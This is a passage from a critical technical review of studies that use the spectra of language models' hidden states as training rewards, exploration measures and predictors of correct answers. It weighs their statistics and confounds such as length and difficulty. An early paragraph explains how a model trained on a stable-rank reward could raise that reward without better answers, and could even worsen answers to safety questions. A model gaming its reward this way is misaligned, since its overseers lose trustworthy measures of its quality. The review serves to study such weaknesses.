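| Reward model trained on human preferences | 27.3 | 62.7 |
| Model's own score from 1 to 5 | 30.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's own yes-or-no judgement | 26.0 | 61.7 |
| Low perplexity | 29.1 | 63.8 |
| Stable rank | 32.4 | 64.7 |

Using stable rank as the reward gave the best average score in both models. The abstract reports gains of 10% in science and 19% in mathematics, but these are relative to training with the reward model, which made Qwen slightly worse. With stable rank, Qwen gained 1.2 points in science and 4.4 in mathematics over the untrained model. More than half of the mathematics gain came from one test of 30 problems, where correct answers rose from one to four. DeepSeek gained 6.2 points with stable rank and 5.3 with a reward for low perplexity, so most of its improvement did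 not require a spectral reward. Tang and Yang include no control with random rewards and give no margins of error for these scores.

A model can also raise its stable rank without improving its answers. When the tokens' hidden states have equal length, stable rank cannot exceed one divided by their average cosine, so a high reward requires text whose hidden states have a low average cosine. Computing the reward with a frozen model does not prevent this, because the model being trained can still change the text. Random words might raise stable rank, although Skean and colleagues found that such words raised entropy less in deeper layers than in early ones. Tang and Yang's training penalised moving away from the original model and lasted only 300 or 400 steps. Both limit how far a model can exploit the reward, so the experiments do not show what stronger optimisation would do.

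On RewardBench's safety questions, ranking responses by Llama 3.1 8B's stable rank put the preferred one first in only 43.9% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Training with stable rank as the reward could therefore make the model's answers to such questions worse while the reward went up.

### Effective rank as exploration

Reinforcement learning has to balance trying new approaches (exploration) with refining those that work. Researchers often measure exploration by the entropy of next-token probabilities. In *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead measure it by the effective rank of a response's last-layer hidden states, computed from unsquared singular values. They studied models trained on mathematics problems whose answers software can check.

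Training improved performance in both model families studied, but effective rank rose in Qwen and fell in Llama. Incorrect responses often had a higher effective rank than correct ones, which agrees with Tang and Yang's result for the same measure on mathematics. If wide exploration within an answer were a sign of success, one would expect correct responses to have the higher effective rank.

Huang and colleagues also track how the rank grows as the response gets longer. Let $m_j$ be the effective rank at the $j$-th checkpoint, computed from all the response's tokens so far. They compare it with the average at earlier checkpoints,

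$$\delta_j = m_j - \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=1}^{j-1} m_k.$$

The average of $\delta_j$ is the "velocity", which the researchers treat as a measure of exploitation, and the average change in $\delta_j$ is the "acceleration". Wrong responses often had higher velocity, but correct ones consistently had higher acceleration. They conclude that correct reasoning refines its representation at an increasing rate.

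The name "acceleration" is misleading, because rank that grows at a constant rate also gives a positive value. If $m_j = j$, then $\delta_j = j/2$, which rises by 0.5 at each checkpoint. Length could also produce the whole pattern. Suppose that effective rank grows as $10\sqrt{j}$ in every response, right or wrong, and that wrong responses are longer:

| | 4 checkpoints | 16 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
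| Effective rank | 20 | 40 |
| Velocity | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| Acceleration | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The longer response has a higher rank and velocity but a lower acceleration, as the incorrect responses did. Length may not fully explain the difference between correct and incorrect responses, however. If length alone were responsible, rank and velocity would rise together, but Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between them in a DeepSeek model's responses. Comparing correct and incorrect responses of equal length would show whether length is the full explanation.

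They then added a bonus based on rank and velocity to the usual reward, with acceleration controlling the balance between the two. They report gains of up to 21.4 percentage points on a test from China's 2024 university entrance examination. The bonus is harder to exploit than Tang and Yang's reward because the model's answers still have to pass the check. But it rewards rank and velocity, which were often higher in wrong answers, so a gain in accuracy does not establish that either measures good reasoning.

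### Expansion and compression during training

Effective rank also both rises and falls during pretraining. Li and colleagues measured it at many points in the training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using a version of RankMe based on squared singular values. Each row of their matrix is the last token's hidden state for one of 15,000 web texts, so the measure describes how differently the model represents different texts.

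Effective rank changed in three phases during training. It fell sharply while the learning rate was rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, and finally declined as variance became concentrated in the leading directions. OLMo-2 7B later showed signs of further expansion and compression. In a simplified model, all three phases appeared only when some classes were much more frequent than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some words occur far more often than others and the vocabulary has more entries than the hidden state has dimensions.

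To relate the phases to behaviour, the researchers compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a simple program based on how often word sequences occur in the training data. Agreement with this program peaked towards the end of the expansion, which suggests that the models were then learning short phrases. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, rose mostly during compression.

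A model can therefore have the same effective rank twice in one training run, once as the rank rises and again as it falls, but with very different abilities. Model size does not explain this difference, because it stays fixed within a run, but the amount of training could. The spectrum changes alongside everything the model learns, so the timing alone cannot show that compression improves factual answers.

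Later training also moved the spectrum in both directions. Learning from example answers and preference pairs expanded the representations and improved results on data like the training examples, but made models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers compressed the representations and reduced the variety of sampled answers. This is the study's closest result to behavioural consistency, since less varied samples usually agree more. It fits the hypothesis that concentration and consistency go together, but the same training changed both, and rewarding correct answers could make a model's answers less varied regardless of its effect on the spectrum.

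Huang and colleagues' results do not contradict this compression. The rise they found in Qwen was across the tokens within a response. They also found that effective rank rose across responses to different problems, but they measured this on the model's own mathematical answers, averaged over tokens, whereas Li and colleagues used the same web texts throughout training.

### Comparing models by their spread

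Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that models with greater dispersion, defined as the average cosine distance between hidden states, tend to have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. They found this in several model families and on several kinds of text. Low dispersion means a high average cosine, which for vectors of unit length implies a high uncentred top share, so dispersion is related to this spectral measure though it is not one itself.

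Larger models usually predict text better, so size could account for part of a correlation across models. The researchers' training experiment is stronger evidence. They added an objective that pushes hidden states apart, and perplexity improved. But effective rank fell during the compression phase of pretraining while the loss kept falling, so spread and prediction need not improve together. Viswanathan and colleagues also found a higher intrinsic dimension in texts that were harder to predict.

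Dispersion may be useful for sorting texts by difficulty without labels, as *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* proposes. The version presented at the ICLR conference also proposes using it to predict accuracy in new domains. Neither use requires dispersion to measure anything beyond difficulty.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computed effective rank and participation ratio for eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the pooled last-layer hidden states of tokens from 100 prompts. By contrast, models with higher values here tended to do worse on three standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. None of these correlations was significant. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to reach the 5% level.

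The researchers also designed a task to suit their measures better, in which models had to continue sequences of symbols with a hidden pattern, such as "DYDYDY". Scores correlated at −0.79 with the participation ratio and −0.71 with effective rank, so models with more compact hidden states tended to do better. Both correlations are significant without a correction for multiple tests. On an existing task of completing bracket sequences, the rank correlation with effective rank was −0.69 and narrowly missed significance.

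Part of the association could come from how Chakraborty and colleagues scale the measures. They divide each by the largest value it could take, which is normally the number of coordinates in a hidden state. A model that uses 300 of 1,000 directions scores 0.3, while a wider model that uses 300 of 5,000 scores 0.06. Larger models are usually wider, so they can look more compact without using fewer directions. The correlations with the logarithm of model size were −0.41 for effective rank and −0.51 for the participation ratio.

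In their results, next-token entropy had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but this shrank to −0.29 after they controlled for model size. Entropy describes the output probabilities rather than the hidden-state spectrum, but the spectral correlations need the same control.

### Questions a model cannot answer

Wang and colleagues designed the gradient-based ratio of ranks, which reduces the effect of prompt length, to predict whether a model can answer a question. They calculate the ratio in every layer and train a classifier on the values. They label a question as answerable if enough of the model's sampled answers are correct. One version works before the model answers, using a gradient that would make the next-token prediction more certain. The other works after the model answers, using the gradient that would make that answer more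 probable.

Both versions were tested on six question sets and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.69 to 0.93 for the version measured before the answer and 0.76 to 0.96 for the one measured after it. The early version worked best on simple factual questions, and the later one was better on competition mathematics and on questions that combine several facts. A classifier trained directly on hidden states had a lower AUROC than the better version in every case. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the classifier had higher accuracy in all three models, but its AUROC was close to chance.

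Length does not explain all of this. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on short inputs and tested it on long ones, then did the reverse. On three sets of factual questions, the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. Adding or removing retrieved documents between training and testing gave similar results. Difficulty is harder to rule out, because a question a model cannot answer is by definition difficult for that model.

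The spectral values for answerable questions overlapped with those for the rest, and the whole profile across layers separated the two groups better than the average ratio or the ratio in a single layer. The gradient's rank on its own was also a strong predictor in most tests. Much of the information therefore comes from how the model would have to change, which the hidden-state spectrum does not measure.

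The study also comes close to testing consistency. The researchers reworded the questions and found that their classifier's accuracy changed less than that of other methods. But to keep the labels fixed, they discarded questions where rewording made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Comparing the rank profiles of the discarded and remaining questions would show whether the method can detect inconsistency. The labels alone cannot show this, because "unanswerable" covers both a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and one that gives many different answers.

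### A claim of perfect prediction

*The Spectral Geometry of Thought* (Liu, 2026) reports that the decay exponent of a model's hidden-state spectrum can separate right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Liu fits the exponent to the singular values, which gives half the value that the covariance eigenvalues would give.

Liu gave 200 mathematics and logic problems to each of six models and recorded the hidden states. He trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest, rotating until every problem had been in the test set. He did this for four groups of layers and for individual layers, and reported the best result for each model.

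| Model | Problems solved | Best group of layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 56% | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| Phi-2 | 27% | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29% | 0.947 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 36% | 0.945 | 0.808 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0% | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Pythia solved no problems, so its AUC is undefined. Liu counts it as 0.5, which gives an average of 0.893 across the six models. Without Pythia, the average is 0.972.

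Searching many layers cannot explain a perfect score, because with 130 right and 70 wrong answers, the best of about 30 unrelated measures would typically reach an AUC of only 0.6 by chance. The exponent must have separated the two groups in this set of problems, but possibly only because it differs between types of problem. If a model solves nearly all short sums and fails nearly all long puzzles, any measure that differs between sums and puzzles will predict correctness. Splitting the problems at random does not prevent this, because both types appear in the training and test sets.

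The layer-by-layer results support this explanation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC was already 0.937 at layer 0, before the network had done most of its processing. The problem's wording or length could account for a score that high. Liu reports no comparison with a classifier that uses only the problem's length or category.

With his formula, the exponent may even measure the length of the text. He centres the hidden states across tokens, so one singular value is always zero when a text has fewer tokens than a hidden state has coordinates. As he describes it, the fit includes every singular value, and rounding would turn the zero into a tiny number with a very negative logarithm. If all the other singular values are equal and this one is a millionth of their size, the fitted exponent is 0.97 for 20 tokens and 0.07 for 200. Discarding near-zero values would avoid the problem, but he does not mention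 doing so.

Liu also tested 40 problems of new kinds, such as tracing computer code and everyday arithmetic. The AUC fell to 0.60 ± 0.10 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.44 ± 0.29 for Qwen2.5 3B, neither clearly better than chance. Liu acknowledges that this limits how far the finding generalises, although the paper's title still refers to "perfect correctness prediction".

The sign of the effect also varies. Liu's explanation is that successful reasoning spreads over more directions and so has a lower exponent. Correct answers did have a lower average exponent in Qwen2.5 7B (0.94 against 1.01), but they had a higher one in Qwen2.5 3B (1.06 against 1.04). On the new problems, correct answers had the higher exponent in the last layer of both models.
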